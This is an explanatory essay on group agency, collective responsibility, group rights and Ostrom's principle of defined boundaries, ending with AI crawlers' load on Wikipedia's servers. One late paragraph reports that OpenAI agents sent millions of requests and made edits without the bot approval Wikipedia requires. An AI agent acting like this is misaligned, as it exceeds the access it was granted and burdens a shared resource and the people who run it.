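Pfeiffer thinks the difference is one of degree. His main example is Kitty Genovese's neighbours, who supposedly watched passively as a man murdered her in New York in 1964. Later researchers found that newspapers had greatly exaggerated how many people saw the attack. French treats the neighbours as an aggregate. Pfeiffer imagines that a woman on the second floor glanced at a man on the third, saw that he was calm, and so did nothing. The neighbours might also have had informal leaders and a shared wish to stay on good terms with the building's manager.

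Pfeiffer made up these details to show what a sociologist might find, so they are not evidence about the actual neighbours. They also describe influence that falls short of a procedure, because nothing in the building made the calm man's reaction count as a decision by all of them. Still, groups can have each of French's characteristics to different degrees.

Membership is an unreliable guide too. Pfeiffer imagines retired employees of Gulf Oil who say that it "just isn't the same company". They may say this when it commits a crime but call it their old company when it does well. People who collect its debts have good reason to treat it as the same company. As with the legal boundary of a river, whether it counts as the same company depends partly on what people want to use the answer for.

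French also argued that some descriptions fit only groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), his examples include "disbanded" and "elected a president". The argument shows that some statements about a group are not statements about each member, but it does not establish agency, because a crowd can disperse, which no individual can do, without deciding to.

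### Crowds, mobs and publics

A crowd is a large number of people gathered in one place. The French writer Gustave Le Bon claimed in 1895 that people in a crowd lose their individual judgment, catch one another's emotions and come under the control of a collective mind. The American sociologist Herbert Blumer distinguished several kinds of crowd, including the "acting crowd", which has an objective but no established rules for pursuing it. A mob is an acting crowd that threatens or attacks its target.

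For Blumer, a public consists of people who face an issue, disagree about it and discuss it, so they need not meet in one place. In 1927 the American philosopher John Dewey instead defined a public as everyone seriously affected by a transaction between other people, when its effects need systematic control. Dewey's public can exist before its members know of one another. The people who breathe a factory's smoke are an example, and Dewey thought they needed officials to act for them.

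| | Represents the world | Has aims | Acts on both with some consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Findings of fact | To decide cases by law | Yes, within its cases |
| Company | Accounts and reports that it adopts | Set by its board | Mostly |
| Crowd leaving a stadium | No | No | No |
| Mob | Only while members happen to agree | A shared target | No |
| Reading public | Many opinions but no settled view | No | No |

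The people leaving a stadium may all want to get home, but they have no aim as a group. The flow through the gates results from each person's steps, much as a forest's response to drought results from the responses of its trees. A mob comes closer to agency, because its members may all believe that a man is guilty and want to hurt him. But it fails the third condition, because it has no way of revising its belief. If someone shouts that the real culprit has confessed, some members may leave and others may press on.

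A newspaper's readers form a public in Blumer's sense only when they argue about an issue, and in Dewey's sense only when something affects them all. An opinion poll does not give either kind of public a common aim or a way of acting on one. The newspaper itself is usually a company, which can decide what to print.

### Order in the St Pauls riot

A riot in England in 1980 suggests that crowds can act consistently, contrary to Le Bon's picture of them. On 2 April, police raided a café in St Pauls, a poor district of Bristol with many Black residents. A crowd fought the police, who withdrew for several hours. The psychologist Stephen Reicher studied the riot, partly by interviewing participants.

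He found that the rioters shared limits on targets and on place. They mostly left homes and small local shops alone, and they drove the police out of St Pauls but did not riot in the rest of the city. While the police were away, some rioters directed traffic. The Open University's *Social identities and the dynamics of crowds* lists the targets as the police, financial institutions and symbols of luxury, and connects them with how participants saw themselves. To some of them, being from St Pauls meant being oppressed by the police, exploited by financial institutions and poor in a rich society.

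Reicher argues that people in a crowd often act on a shared identity instead of losing their own. *The evolving normative dimensions of "riot"* describes a later version of his model, in which people who see themselves as members of the same group share a sense of what conduct is appropriate and possible. This shared sense lets them act together and limits what they do.

Some of Reicher's evidence came from participants, who had reason to make the riot seem principled. The pattern of damage is stronger evidence because it does not depend on their accounts. This one riot refutes the claim that crowds are mindless by nature, though it cannot show that all crowds restrain themselves.

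A shared identity guides people when they already agree about what their group stands for, as the rioters apparently did about banks, but it doesn't give them a way to settle disagreements. If a grocer lived in St Pauls, overcharged his neighbours and was friendly with the police, one rioter might want to break his window and another to protect it, and both could appeal to being from St Pauls. Judges who disagree like this vote, and the losers accept the result as the court's, but the crowd had no such procedure. If a police commander had offered to free everyone under arrest in return for calm, nobody could have accepted on the crowd's behalf, so anyone who kept throwing stones would not have broken a promise.

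The St Pauls crowd therefore arguably had limits, which its members themselves respected, and shared standards, one of French's three characteristics. But it had no way to settle questions that its standards left open.

### Blame for failing to organize

A group that cannot decide anything may still seem to be at fault. The American philosopher Virginia Held defended this idea in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In her best-known case, strangers in a subway car watch one person attack another and do nothing. Schmid's *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (2016) adapts the case so that the attacker is stronger than any single passenger, but two together could stop him.

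Held argues that if it is obvious what the passengers should do, people would hold the collection responsible for "its failure to act as a group". In another of her cases, bystanders could save an injured man only by working together, but they argue about how to do it until he bleeds to death. She thinks the members of a random collection can sometimes be responsible for not turning it into an organized group, even if none of them is responsible for failing to carry out the rescue.

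Held also claims that if a random collection is responsible, so is every member, though perhaps to very different degrees. Schmid objects with the example of a passenger who calls the police and asks the others to help her stop the attack, but they all look away. She has done everything she reasonably could, so she is not to blame at all. Saying that the collection at fault is everyone except her doesn't answer the objection, because the group that failed to act should have included her.

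Sara Rachel Chant argues that a collection can be responsible when no member is. She imagines three people who hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby dies of thirst. None of them can safely lower a gun alone, but together they could save the child, so Chant concludes that they are responsible only as a collection. Schmid finds the case striking but thinks it leaves out what makes the failure the collection's own.

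He answers that strangers can know something together, as a "we". If the passengers are jointly aware of the attack and of what "we" should do, the failure is theirs even without any organization. The blame then passes to those who refused to help, which spares the innocent passenger. But joint awareness is hard to establish in a subway car where people avoid one another's eyes, because each may know about the attack without knowing that the others see it as their shared concern.

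Petersson's requirement is easier to check. He imagines two people who could have lifted a girder off an injured man together, though neither could have done it alone. If they had no way to communicate, neither is to blame. If one refused even to consider acting together, that person is individually to blame. But if they agreed to lift and then argued over whether to pull on "three" or on "ten" until the man died, Petersson thinks the pair may be to blame as a group, because both were thinking about the group's options and handled them badly.

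Other critics question whether Held's collections are really random. According to Petersson, Stanley Bates observed that the groups in her examples all have at least an informal decision procedure and discuss what to do. Bates's point fits the bystanders who argue over the injured man better than the passengers who sit in silence. More sceptical philosophers reject group blame altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous" because it blames people for what others did.

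Held's argument raises a further puzzle if the collection itself has to do the organizing. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how people can take the step that makes them a group agent unless they are one already. In small cases, individuals seem to take that step one at a time. One passenger says "Let's stop this", another nods, and the two now have a shared plan. The duty to organize can therefore fall on individuals, and Held's critics have least reason to deny this part of her view.

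That duty is harder to extend to whole populations. Petersson considers the claim that a country's inhabitants are to blame for not overthrowing a regime, and points out that some may be shepherds who know nothing about politics, while the regime may prevent the rest from communicating. Even fair blame doesn't make a collection able to consent. The silent passengers, for example, may share the blame for the attack, but nobody in the car could agree to anything for all of them.

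### Wikipedia's editors and leaderless movements

Anyone can edit most pages of the English Wikipedia, and its editors come and go. They still have all three of French's characteristics. They settle disputes by discussion under written policies, they block people who break the rules, and they elect a committee to judge the hardest conflicts. In January 2012 about 1,800 people debated whether to close the site for a day in protest at two American bills against online piracy. Three administrators judged that the discussion had reached agreement, and the site closed on 18 January.

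Most editors' absence from that debate is a weak reason to doubt that they form a group agent, since most shareholders take no part in a company's decisions either. A stronger reason is that separate discussions on Wikipedia can reach conflicting results, and no board reviews them all. The editors are best understood as a group agent for the questions that their procedures cover, which do not include selling the servers, because those belong to the Wikimedia Foundation.

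Leaderless protest movements are further from being agents. The yellow vest protests began in France in November 2018, after people used social media to organize against a rise in fuel tax. Later that month eight protesters came forward as spokespeople, but many others denied that anyone had chosen them. When the prime minister invited representatives to talks, only two came, and one soon left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Larry May thinks an action is collective only if some people have the authority to present their own actions as the group's. The yellow vests had shared demands and a recognizable uniform, but nobody had that authority.

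Part of such a movement can still be a group agent. In 2011, the Occupy Wall Street camp in New York had a general assembly that tried to reach consensus on proposals. The assembly could decide where to put the camp's kitchen, but it could not make decisions for protesters in Oakland or London.

### What an AI system could respect

A rule that requires an AI system to respect a group's decisions makes sense only if the group can make decisions. It would apply to the court, the company and, within limits, Wikipedia's editors, but not to the stadium crowd or the newspaper's readers, who have decided nothing as a group.

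Developers might try to fill this gap by having the system work out what such a group wants. Suppose an AI system manages a housing estate and polls the residents about a playground, which everyone agrees should close if and only if it is dangerous and too expensive to repair. If the residents split into three equal groups whose answers match those of the judges, two thirds think the playground is dangerous, two thirds think repairs cost too much, and two thirds want it to stay open. The system can close the playground based on the first two answers or keep it open based on the third. Either way, the system determines the result by choosing the procedure, and this would be true even if it knew every resident's opinion perfectly.

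A residents' association could settle the matter by adopting a procedure in advance, as groups that share a fishery or a pasture often do. If the residents have no association, the system can report the answers and leave the choice to whoever has the authority. It should not describe the result as the residents' decision.

An AI system also has to respect a group's decisions without simply obeying them. A company's board can make a genuine decision to dump waste in a river, but the company has no authority over the river or the people who drink from it. The system therefore has to know how far a group's authority extends as well as what the group has decided. It also has to check who is speaking for the group. If it had negotiated with the first yellow vest protester to call himself a spokesman, the agreement would have been with him alone and not with the movement.

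The rule would leave unorganized people exposed in another way. In Petersson's first girder case, two people who might have saved a life could do nothing because they could not communicate. An AI system that shut down a neighbourhood's message board, or buried it in irrelevant posts, could put thousands of people in the same position. It would not override any decision, because they would not yet have made one. Protecting them would require a separate rule against obstructing people's efforts to organize, unless groups that are not agents can have rights of their own.

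## Group rights and group harms

A crowd or a linguistic minority has no way of making decisions, so anyone who thinks it can hold rights has to explain how. In 1999 the political philosopher Peter Jones distinguished two explanations. On the collective conception, the members hold the right jointly, while on the corporate conception, the group holds it as a single entity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, also by Jones, contrasts both with rights that people have individually because they belong to a group. For example, the right of each member of an Indigenous minority to fish in certain waters is an individual right, whereas a people's right to govern itself is a group right because no member could exercise it alone.

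### Rights that members hold jointly

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of collective rights in 1986. He thought that a collective right exists when

- the interests of human beings justify placing someone under a duty,
- these are interests that people have, as members of a group, in a public good (one that nobody can provide to some members without providing it to all), and the right is a right to that good, and
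- no single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

Jones gives the example of a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians. Suppose that safe walkways would cost $2 million a year and be worth $50 a year to each pedestrian. The city has no duty to build them for one person. But if there are 60,000 pedestrians, the walkways are worth $3 million a year to them, and together they may have a right to the walkways that none of them has alone. Money is only a crude measure of their interest in safety.

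The pedestrians have no leader, no rules and no list of members. Jones thinks their shared interest is enough for them to hold a right together, even if they aren't a group in any other respect. On this view, a collective right requires neither a group agent nor a sharp line between members and others. Dwight Newman, a Canadian legal scholar, points out that if the members hold the right jointly, the right-holder changes whenever someone joins or leaves. Jones replies that this may make little practical difference as long as the interest stays much the same.

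Adina Preda rejects the collective conception in *Group rights and shared interests*. She argues that sharing an interest cannot make it weightier. Many weak interests may add up to a reason for building the walkways, but then the right follows from the duty, whereas Raz wanted rights to explain duties. If a new interest did emerge that was more than the sum of the members' interests, it would belong to the group, and the conception would be corporate rather than collective.

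Her argument is a problem for Raz's theory of rights, but it leaves the city's duty in place. A more practical worry is that the right depends on how many pedestrians there are. If the city shrank to 30,000 of them, the walkways would be worth only $1.5 million and the right would lapse, even though the streets would be just as dangerous for those who remained.

### Groups with standing of their own

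Corporate rights require a group that matters morally apart from its members. Philosophers who think that rights protect choices hold that a group has this standing only if it can act as an agent, which limits corporate rights to organized bodies such as companies and churches. Others think that rights protect interests, and some of them extend corporate rights to cultural groups and hockey teams. A football club, for example, may benefit from dropping a weak player who badly wants to stay. The club's interest in winning comes from its own aims and can't be worked out by adding up what its players want for themselves.

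Because the group is a separate entity, it can hold rights against its own members, which it could not do if the members held those rights jointly. This alarms many liberals, because people cannot easily leave an ethnic or religious group, and a conservative elite may use the group's rights to silence women or dissenters.

Unclear boundaries are also a greater problem for the corporate conception, because a right that belongs to one entity is hard to apply if nobody can tell which entity that is. Cultural groups overlap, contain smaller groups and belong to larger ones, so some critics think granting a right can create the group that supposedly already held it.

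### The loss of a language

A harm to a group is reducible if a complete account of the harms to particular people, members or not, leaves nothing out. The loss of a language seems a promising example of an irreducible harm, because nobody can converse alone. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of Eyak, an Alaskan language, had no other native speaker to talk to for years before she died in 2008.

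Denise Réaume, a Canadian legal scholar, calls goods of this kind participatory, because each person can enjoy them only if others do too. She argues that only groups can have rights to them. She means rights against outsiders, such as a right against the majority suppressing the language, and she does not think speakers may force their neighbours to use it. But a good that people can enjoy only together is still good for each of them. The loss of Eyak deprived Smith Jones of conversation and younger Eyak people of a language they might have spoken. Réaume's argument therefore supports group rights without showing that the harm is irreducible.

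The reductionist's task is harder if speakers give up their language willingly, for example by raising their children in the national language to help them find better jobs. The best reply is that these children can still be worse off. Unlike the toads that are never conceived when their species dies out, a child who never learns her grandparents' language exists and may miss it. If neither she nor anyone else is worse off, a reductionist can regret the loss of something beautiful or interesting without calling it a harm.

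Raz's reliance on numbers is awkward for language rights, because the most endangered languages have the fewest speakers. On his account, a community of 200 has a weaker claim to a television channel than one of 200,000. He can partly make up for this by counting the interests of outsiders who want the language to survive.

### Genocide

The Genocide Convention of 1948 seems to treat a group as the victim of a crime. It defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". The acts are killing members, seriously harming them, imposing conditions meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births and forcibly transferring children to another group. The convention protects a scattered people with no government as much as an organized nation, so a group does not have to be an agent to be protected.

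Reductionists can point out that all five acts of genocide are done to people, and that the group appears only in what the perpetrator intends. Many countries similarly punish an assault more severely if the attacker acted from racial hatred, without treating a race as the victim. Genocide also harms the survivors, who lose their community and live in fear.

This explanation works less well when there are no survivors. Suppose one killer murders 1,000 members of a people of a million, and another murders all 1,000 members of a small people. The second massacre leaves no members to grieve or be afraid, yet many would consider it worse. A reductionist can answer that its victims also lost the hope that their people would continue, and that the rest of humanity lost a culture. But the first answer makes the additional wrong depend on what the victims happened to hope for. The corporate conception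 is most attractive here because it can count the destruction of the people itself as a further harm.

Even so, courts have to identify the group. In 1998 the international tribunal for Rwanda considered whether the Tutsi, who shared a language and culture with the Hutu, were an ethnic group. The judges relied partly on the identity cards that classified every Rwandan by ethnicity and on how witnesses described themselves. The official classification helped to mark out the people whom the killers targeted.

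### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. The World's *Settlement with Havasupai tribe means $700,000 for unauthorized use of DNA* (2013) reports that some members gave blood to university researchers in 1989 for a study of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and inbreeding, and one study supported the theory that the ancestors of Native Americans crossed a land bridge from Asia. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding as highly taboo in Havasupai culture. Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities* reports that members discovered the other studies in 2003 and that the tribe sued in 2004.

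*The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that on 20 April 2010 Arizona State University agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, an average of about $17,000 each. The tribe as a body also got its blood samples back and a commitment from the university's governing board to work with it on health, education and economic development, according to Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010). University officials denied wrongdoing, according to Inside Higher Ed. Because a settlement is a compromise, it does not establish that the tribe suffered a harm of its own.

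Much of the harm is harm to individuals, since the donors said they had agreed only to research on diabetes. We can isolate the rest by supposing that every donor had agreed to the studies of migration and inbreeding. The donors would have no complaint about consent, but the results would still concern members of the tribe who never gave blood. A woman in the tribe might find strangers discussing her family's supposed inbreeding, or read a scientific paper that contradicts what her grandparents taught her about where her people came from.

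The reductionist's best reply is that she and the others are each harmed as individuals. This is plausible, but it does not give any one of them a right to stop the study. One relative's discomfort may not outweigh useful medical research, though the interests of all the members together might. Someone can therefore believe that every harm here falls on individuals and still accept a group right of the kind Raz describes.

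Defenders of the corporate conception can add that the tribe has a government, and that researchers wrong the tribe when they ignore its government's decisions about research, even if few members mind. A reductionist may answer that the government's authority matters only because it serves the members. Similarly, Christian List and Philip Pettit think that organized groups in general have rights of their own, but only those that benefit individual people.

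### Groups that software creates

Companies now make decisions about groups whose members don't know the groups exist. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes* explains that software can group people by their browser or by how they scroll, and that these groups can affect who gets a loan or a job. People can be placed in such a group without having supplied any of the data used to create it. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) says that statistical patterns can reveal something about queer people who were not in the original data, which may expose them to harassment or discrimination.

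*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of an electricity company that demands a €1,000 deposit from people who own a certain type of car, were born in a certain period and share some other traits. The group has the same mix of ages, sexes and ethnicities as the country, so its members have no obvious claim under laws against discrimination on those grounds. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Sandra Wachter finds that the law protects such groups only if they correspond to an already protected group, which they rarely do.

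Reductionism is easiest to defend here, because the harm consists entirely of individual customers having to pay deposits. But the customers may still need to act together. If a deposit costs each of them €30 a year in lost interest, few will hire a lawyer. Together, 5,000 such customers would lose €150,000 a year, and their shared interest could justify a duty to audit the company's software. They could have a collective right to that audit without knowing about one another, but on the usual accounts they could not have a corporate right, because they have no organization and no shared identity or aims.

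Nobody can object on such a group's behalf while its members don't know it exists. According to Data-Pop Alliance, even the analysts may not know that they are singling out a group. Members may discover what the company is doing and organize, but by then a new version of the software may have sorted them differently.

Individual complaints can sometimes reveal a pattern of harm to a group. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) presents a method that keeps a score for each group and updates it with every report of harm. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of users, and investigators want to know whether it files more than twice its share of the reports. They could multiply the group's score by 1.8 for each report from the group and by 0.8 for each report from anyone else. If half the reports come from the group, the score grows on average by a factor of 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44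 for every two reports. With 100 groups and a 5 per cent limit on the chance of ever flagging any group wrongly, the score has to rise from 1 to 100/0.05, or 2,000, before the group is flagged, which takes about 42 reports.

The method therefore needs no spokesman for the group, but someone must first put the group on the list, and people must notice that something has happened to them. A customer who pays the deposit may not notice, for example, if she assumes that everyone pays it.

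Recent proposals differ on who should hold the right. *The group right to privacy in the age of AI* (2026) defends privacy rights for groups as distinct from their members, which is the corporate conception. *The group right to mutual privacy* starts from people's shared interests and common vulnerability to algorithmic sorting. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. In *Closing the EU Collective Redress Gap* (2025), Liubomir Nikiforov proposes that European collective lawsuits include affected people unless they opt out, and that groups other than consumers be allowed to sue. An opt-out rule suits groups whose members do not know they belong, although a court still needs a workable way to find the people it should compensate.

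### Indigenous control over data

Indigenous peoples have developed rules that address what went wrong in the Havasupai case. First Nations in Canada use the OCAP principles of ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns personal information. In 2019 an international alliance published the CARE principles, which are collective benefit, Indigenous authority to control data, responsibility and ethics. Under rules like these, a researcher would need the community's agreement as well as each donor's.

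Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, applied similar ideas to speech. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of recorded Māori in about ten days and used them to build speech recognition software. It has refused to hand the recordings over to large technology companies, because it wants Māori to benefit from tools built with their language.

These arrangements are largely corporate, since an organization decides for the community. They work best where people accept that organization's authority. A tribal council can speak for the tribe, but it is less clear who can represent the speakers of a language spread across several tribes and cities, or members who disagree with their council.

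### What an AI system would have to know

An AI system that affects a loose collective could follow the collective conception. Suppose a navigation system can shorten drivers' journeys by sending them through a district where many people walk. The pedestrians have no council to ask, but the system could treat their shared safety as a limit on the routes it recommends. To do so, it would have to know

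- what good the people share an interest in,
- roughly how many of them there are and how much it matters to each,
- what protecting that good would cost everyone else, and
- whether any organization has authority to decide the matter for them.

The system doesn't need an exact list of members. In the walkway example, the benefits exceed the $2 million cost once there are more than 40,000 pedestrians. An estimate of 45,000 to 60,000 is precise enough, but 35,000 to 45,000 is not, because that range falls on both sides of the threshold. Unclear membership therefore matters mainly when the interests on each side are nearly balanced. But people also have to give the system a standard for comparing drivers' time with pedestrians' safety.

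The system could not treat the pedestrians' silence as permission, or let one of them waive the limit for the rest. If a city council has authority over traffic, its decision may settle which streets are open to cars. The corporate conception applies to a tribe's decision about research on its members, so the system would also need to know which body speaks for the tribe and what that body may decide.

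If the software creates the group, its developers may be the only people who can discover that the group exists. They would have to check whether people with unusual combinations of traits, including combinations that no law mentions, regularly get worse results. They could then tell those people how the software had classified them, so that someone in the group could object.

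## Ostrom's principle of defined boundaries

People who share a pasture usually need a list of who they are, while the pedestrians of a district can share an interest in safe streets without one. A shared pasture is a commons, a resource that many people use and from which it is hard to exclude others. In 1968 the American ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders will ruin a shared pasture, because each gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only part of the cost of overgrazing. Many scholars concluded that governments or private owners had to take over such resources.

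In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared villages in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had run shared pastures, forests or irrigation canals for generations under their own rules. The rules differed greatly, but she found eight "design principles" behind them, one of which applied only to the larger systems. The first is a clear definition of who may take from the resource and where the resource ends. Ostrom called her list speculative, and she had chosen these villages because their arrangements had lasted.

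### The pastures of Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Its families own their fields and hay meadows privately, but they share the forests and the alp, the high pasture where their cows spend the summer. Ostrom relied on a study of Törbel by the anthropologist Robert Netting. He did not consider the village typical of all Swiss villages, but his study had a major influence on the debate around her book, according to Haller et al.

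On 1 February 1483 the residents of Törbel signed articles that set up an association to regulate the shared land. An outsider who bought a field there gained no right to graze cows on the alp or fell timber. The inhabitants who already held land and water rights decided whether to admit him. An inventory of 1507 records the limits of the communal land, so both parts of Ostrom's principle were in place by then.

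A rule of 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the alp as he could feed through the winter. A family with hay for four cows could send only four, even if it bought two more in spring. A local official fined anyone who sent more and kept half of the fine. Cheating was hard to hide because herdsmen looked after all the cows together, and the villagers counted them at the start of the summer to work out each family's share of the cheese.

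All citizens who own cattle belong to the association. At its annual meeting they discuss the rules and elect officials, who hire the herdsmen and organize repairs to paths and corrals. Owners usually contribute work or fees in proportion to the number of cows they send.

The winter rule ties the size of the herd to the hay in the valley, not to the condition of the alp, so it would protect the grass less well if farmers could buy cheap hay from elsewhere. It also favours families with large meadows, whereas a few other Swiss villages let every citizen send the same number of animals. Ostrom writes that rights in the Swiss commons passed to men who owned property in the village and remained citizens, so the boundary that protected the pasture also denied other people a share of it.

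### Why restraint needs a boundary

Suppose ten families use an alpine pasture, and each cow yields 200 − 2*n* kilograms of cheese in a summer when *n* cows graze there. Suppose also that nobody thinks it worth bringing a cow for less than 40 kilograms.

| What the families do | Outsiders' cows | Total cows | Cheese per cow | Cheese per family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends 8 cows | 0 | 80 | 40 kg | 320 kg |
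| Each sends 5 cows and outsiders may not enter | 0 | 50 | 100 kg | 500 kg |
| Each sends 5 cows and outsiders may enter | 30 | 80 | 40 kg | 200 kg |

If the families can keep outsiders away, each gains 180 kilograms by holding back. If they can't, outsiders bring cows until the yield falls to 40 kilograms again, and each family ends up with 120 kilograms less than if it had never held back. Ostrom's main reason for the principle is that without a boundary, people who look after a resource risk seeing others take the benefit, so they have little reason to restrain themselves.

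Keeping outsiders away does not stop members from taking more. If one of the ten families sends a sixth cow, its share rises from 500 to 588 kilograms, while each of the other families' shares drops to 490. Every family has the same incentive, so Ostrom pairs the boundary with rules that limit what each member takes, as the winter rule did in Törbel.

### Evidence from other commons

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles. They extracted 77 cases from the more detailed studies and recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They split the first principle into one boundary around the users and another around the resource, though not every case had information about both.

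| Boundary | Cases | Successes where it was clear | Successes where it was not | Cases for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 63 | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 53 to 10 |
| Resource | 42 | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 29 to 13 |

Support was rated strong for user boundaries and moderate for resource boundaries. This suggests that a community can sometimes manage a forest without agreeing exactly where it ends, as long as people know who may use it. The comparison is rough because the two ratings are based on different sets of cases.

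It is also unclear how much of the success the boundaries caused. A community that already works well together may find it easier to keep outsiders away. The review describes a similar puzzle in India, where one study found that forests with guards were in worse condition. Its explanation was that villagers hired guards when their forests were already in trouble.

### Boundaries that move

According to Cox and colleagues, the first principle attracted more criticism than any other, most of it theoretical. Matthew Turner, who studied resource management in West Africa, complained that development workers expect a fixed group of people to manage a fixed area. He wrote that spatial boundaries among herders and farmers there are fluid and that the rules of access often change with politics. Maryam Niamir-Fuller described herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, whose territories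 overlap and who negotiate access as needed. Kenneth Ruddle, who has written on traditional fisheries, pointed out that a group's rights may weaken gradually with distance instead of stopping at a line.

Herders have good reason to keep such boundaries loose. Suppose two groups each have a pasture that gets enough rain in half of all years, independently of the other. If the groups keep each other out, each has grass in two years out of four on average. If each admits the other when only one pasture has rain, both have grass in three years out of four, although they share it in two of them.

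Several of these critics say they don't favour open access. A herder who needs a neighbour's permission to graze already faces a rule about who may use the pasture, even if nobody could draw its edge on a map. Some of Ostrom's own examples work this way. In Valencia, some fields have a right to irrigation water only when it is abundant. Japanese villages closed their shared mountain land for most of the year and opened it on set days for particular plants. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey take turns at the fishing sites, so where each may fish keeps changing.

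This reply works better when the boundary's location shifts than when the rules for admission do. If a chief can admit his allies' herds whenever he likes, families that spare the grass in a wet year can't count on finding it in a dry one. But they can count on grazing if the neighbours they admit this year will probably admit them later. A flexible boundary can therefore serve Ostrom's purpose as long as people can predict roughly who will get in and on what terms. Some fishers still prefer a firm boundary. Evelyn Pinkerton and Martin Weinstein, quoted by Cox and colleagues, report that villagers controlled fishing mainly by excluding outsiders from their waters.

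### A boundary that members can redraw

A cell makes its membrane through chemistry, whereas the citizens of Törbel decide on their boundary and can change it by admitting a newcomer or revising the statutes. Two cows grazing on the alp may look the same even though only one is there by right. A citizen who is allowed to send four cows but sends five breaks the rule without bringing an outsider onto the land.

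To find this boundary, an AI system would need the statutes, the list of citizens and the amount of hay each had stored. It could not find the boundary by measuring flows of matter or information. To try out a new kind of fence on the alp, it could ask the association, which is a group agent for the matters its statutes cover.

The boundary protects the alp only for the sake of those who use it. If the citizens decided that a ski resort would earn more than cheese, they could agree to build one, and Ostrom's principle would give them no reason not to. People who value the alpine flowers apart from their usefulness would need a different argument against the resort.

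### AI crawlers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia combines two resources that need different boundaries. Its articles are open to everyone, and reading them doesn't use them up, but the servers that deliver them have limited capacity. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, describe how AI companies strain those servers. All three work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia and its sister projects.

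The strain comes mainly from crawlers, programs that download large numbers of pages automatically. The Foundation stores copies of recently requested pages in data centres near its readers. Human readers tend to want the same few pages, so these copies meet most of their requests. Crawlers also read pages that hardly anyone visits, which the Foundation has to fetch from a distant core data centre at greater cost. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic. If the two figures cover comparable requests, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive.

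The bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media grew by 50 per cent from January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting images for AI models. (Slides in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* give the 50 per cent as growth in total bandwidth.) This growth leaves less capacity for sudden demand from people. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many readers played a long video of one of his debates. Some of the Foundation's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

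Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia, because it offers bulk downloads. That is fair for the text, but an editor who signs as HaeB pointed out in a comment on the Foundation's post that there had been no public bulk download of the media files for over a decade. The Foundation's bot policy at the time limited media downloads to 25 megabits per second. At that rate, copying all 144 million files would have taken almost six years if they averaged four megabytes each. Mueller replied that crawlers also take material that is available in bulk, because companies want one tool that works on every website.

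On 15 January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity had joined Google as paying customers of its commercial service. The service delivers content faster and in larger volumes than the free channels, according to The Tech Portal's *Wikimedia celebrates 25 years of Wikipedia with major Big Tech revenue partnerships* (2026). Mint's *Wikipedia signs AI deal with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity* reports that the Foundation did not disclose the financial terms. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales welcomed the use of its articles to train AI, but said that donors were not giving money to subsidize large AI companies.

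The Foundation did not name OpenAI among its partners. On 5 October 2026 it said that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had sent it millions of requests. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of the Foundation's services in May. The agents had also made some edits, nearly all on test pages, without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. The Foundation asked AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify.

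### Who counts as one user

Ostrom's principle suggests putting the boundary around the servers and leaving the articles open. Readers could come and go freely, while anyone running a program that uses the servers heavily would have to identify it and accept a limit. The Foundation's policy on bots, its paid service and its request to AI companies are all consistent with this approach.

A limit on each user works only if someone has settled what counts as a user. Suppose each user may open two connections at once, and a company runs 1,000 agents. If each agent is a user, the company may open 2,000 connections, but if the company is the user, it may open two. The Japanese villages in Ostrom's book faced a similar problem and gave rights to households instead of individuals, so a large family gained no advantage. A household could not split in two without the village's permission. By the same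 reasoning, a website should count all of a company's agents as one user, and the company should keep their combined traffic within the limit.

This is much harder to enforce online than in a village. Everyone in Törbel could see whose cows were on the alp, and people who expected to be neighbours for decades had reason to care about their reputations. Crawlers can disguise themselves, and a start-up that needs the data only once has little to lose if the Foundation blocks it.

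A boundary can also be too tight. Wikipedia's editors have long had the right to copy the whole site and continue it elsewhere if they lose confidence in the Foundation. HaeB warned that this right would mean little if the Foundation blocked mass downloads without offering another way to get the files. Another of Ostrom's principles is that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them. The volunteers who write the articles and take the photographs therefore have a claim to a say in the limits, even though the Foundation owns the servers.

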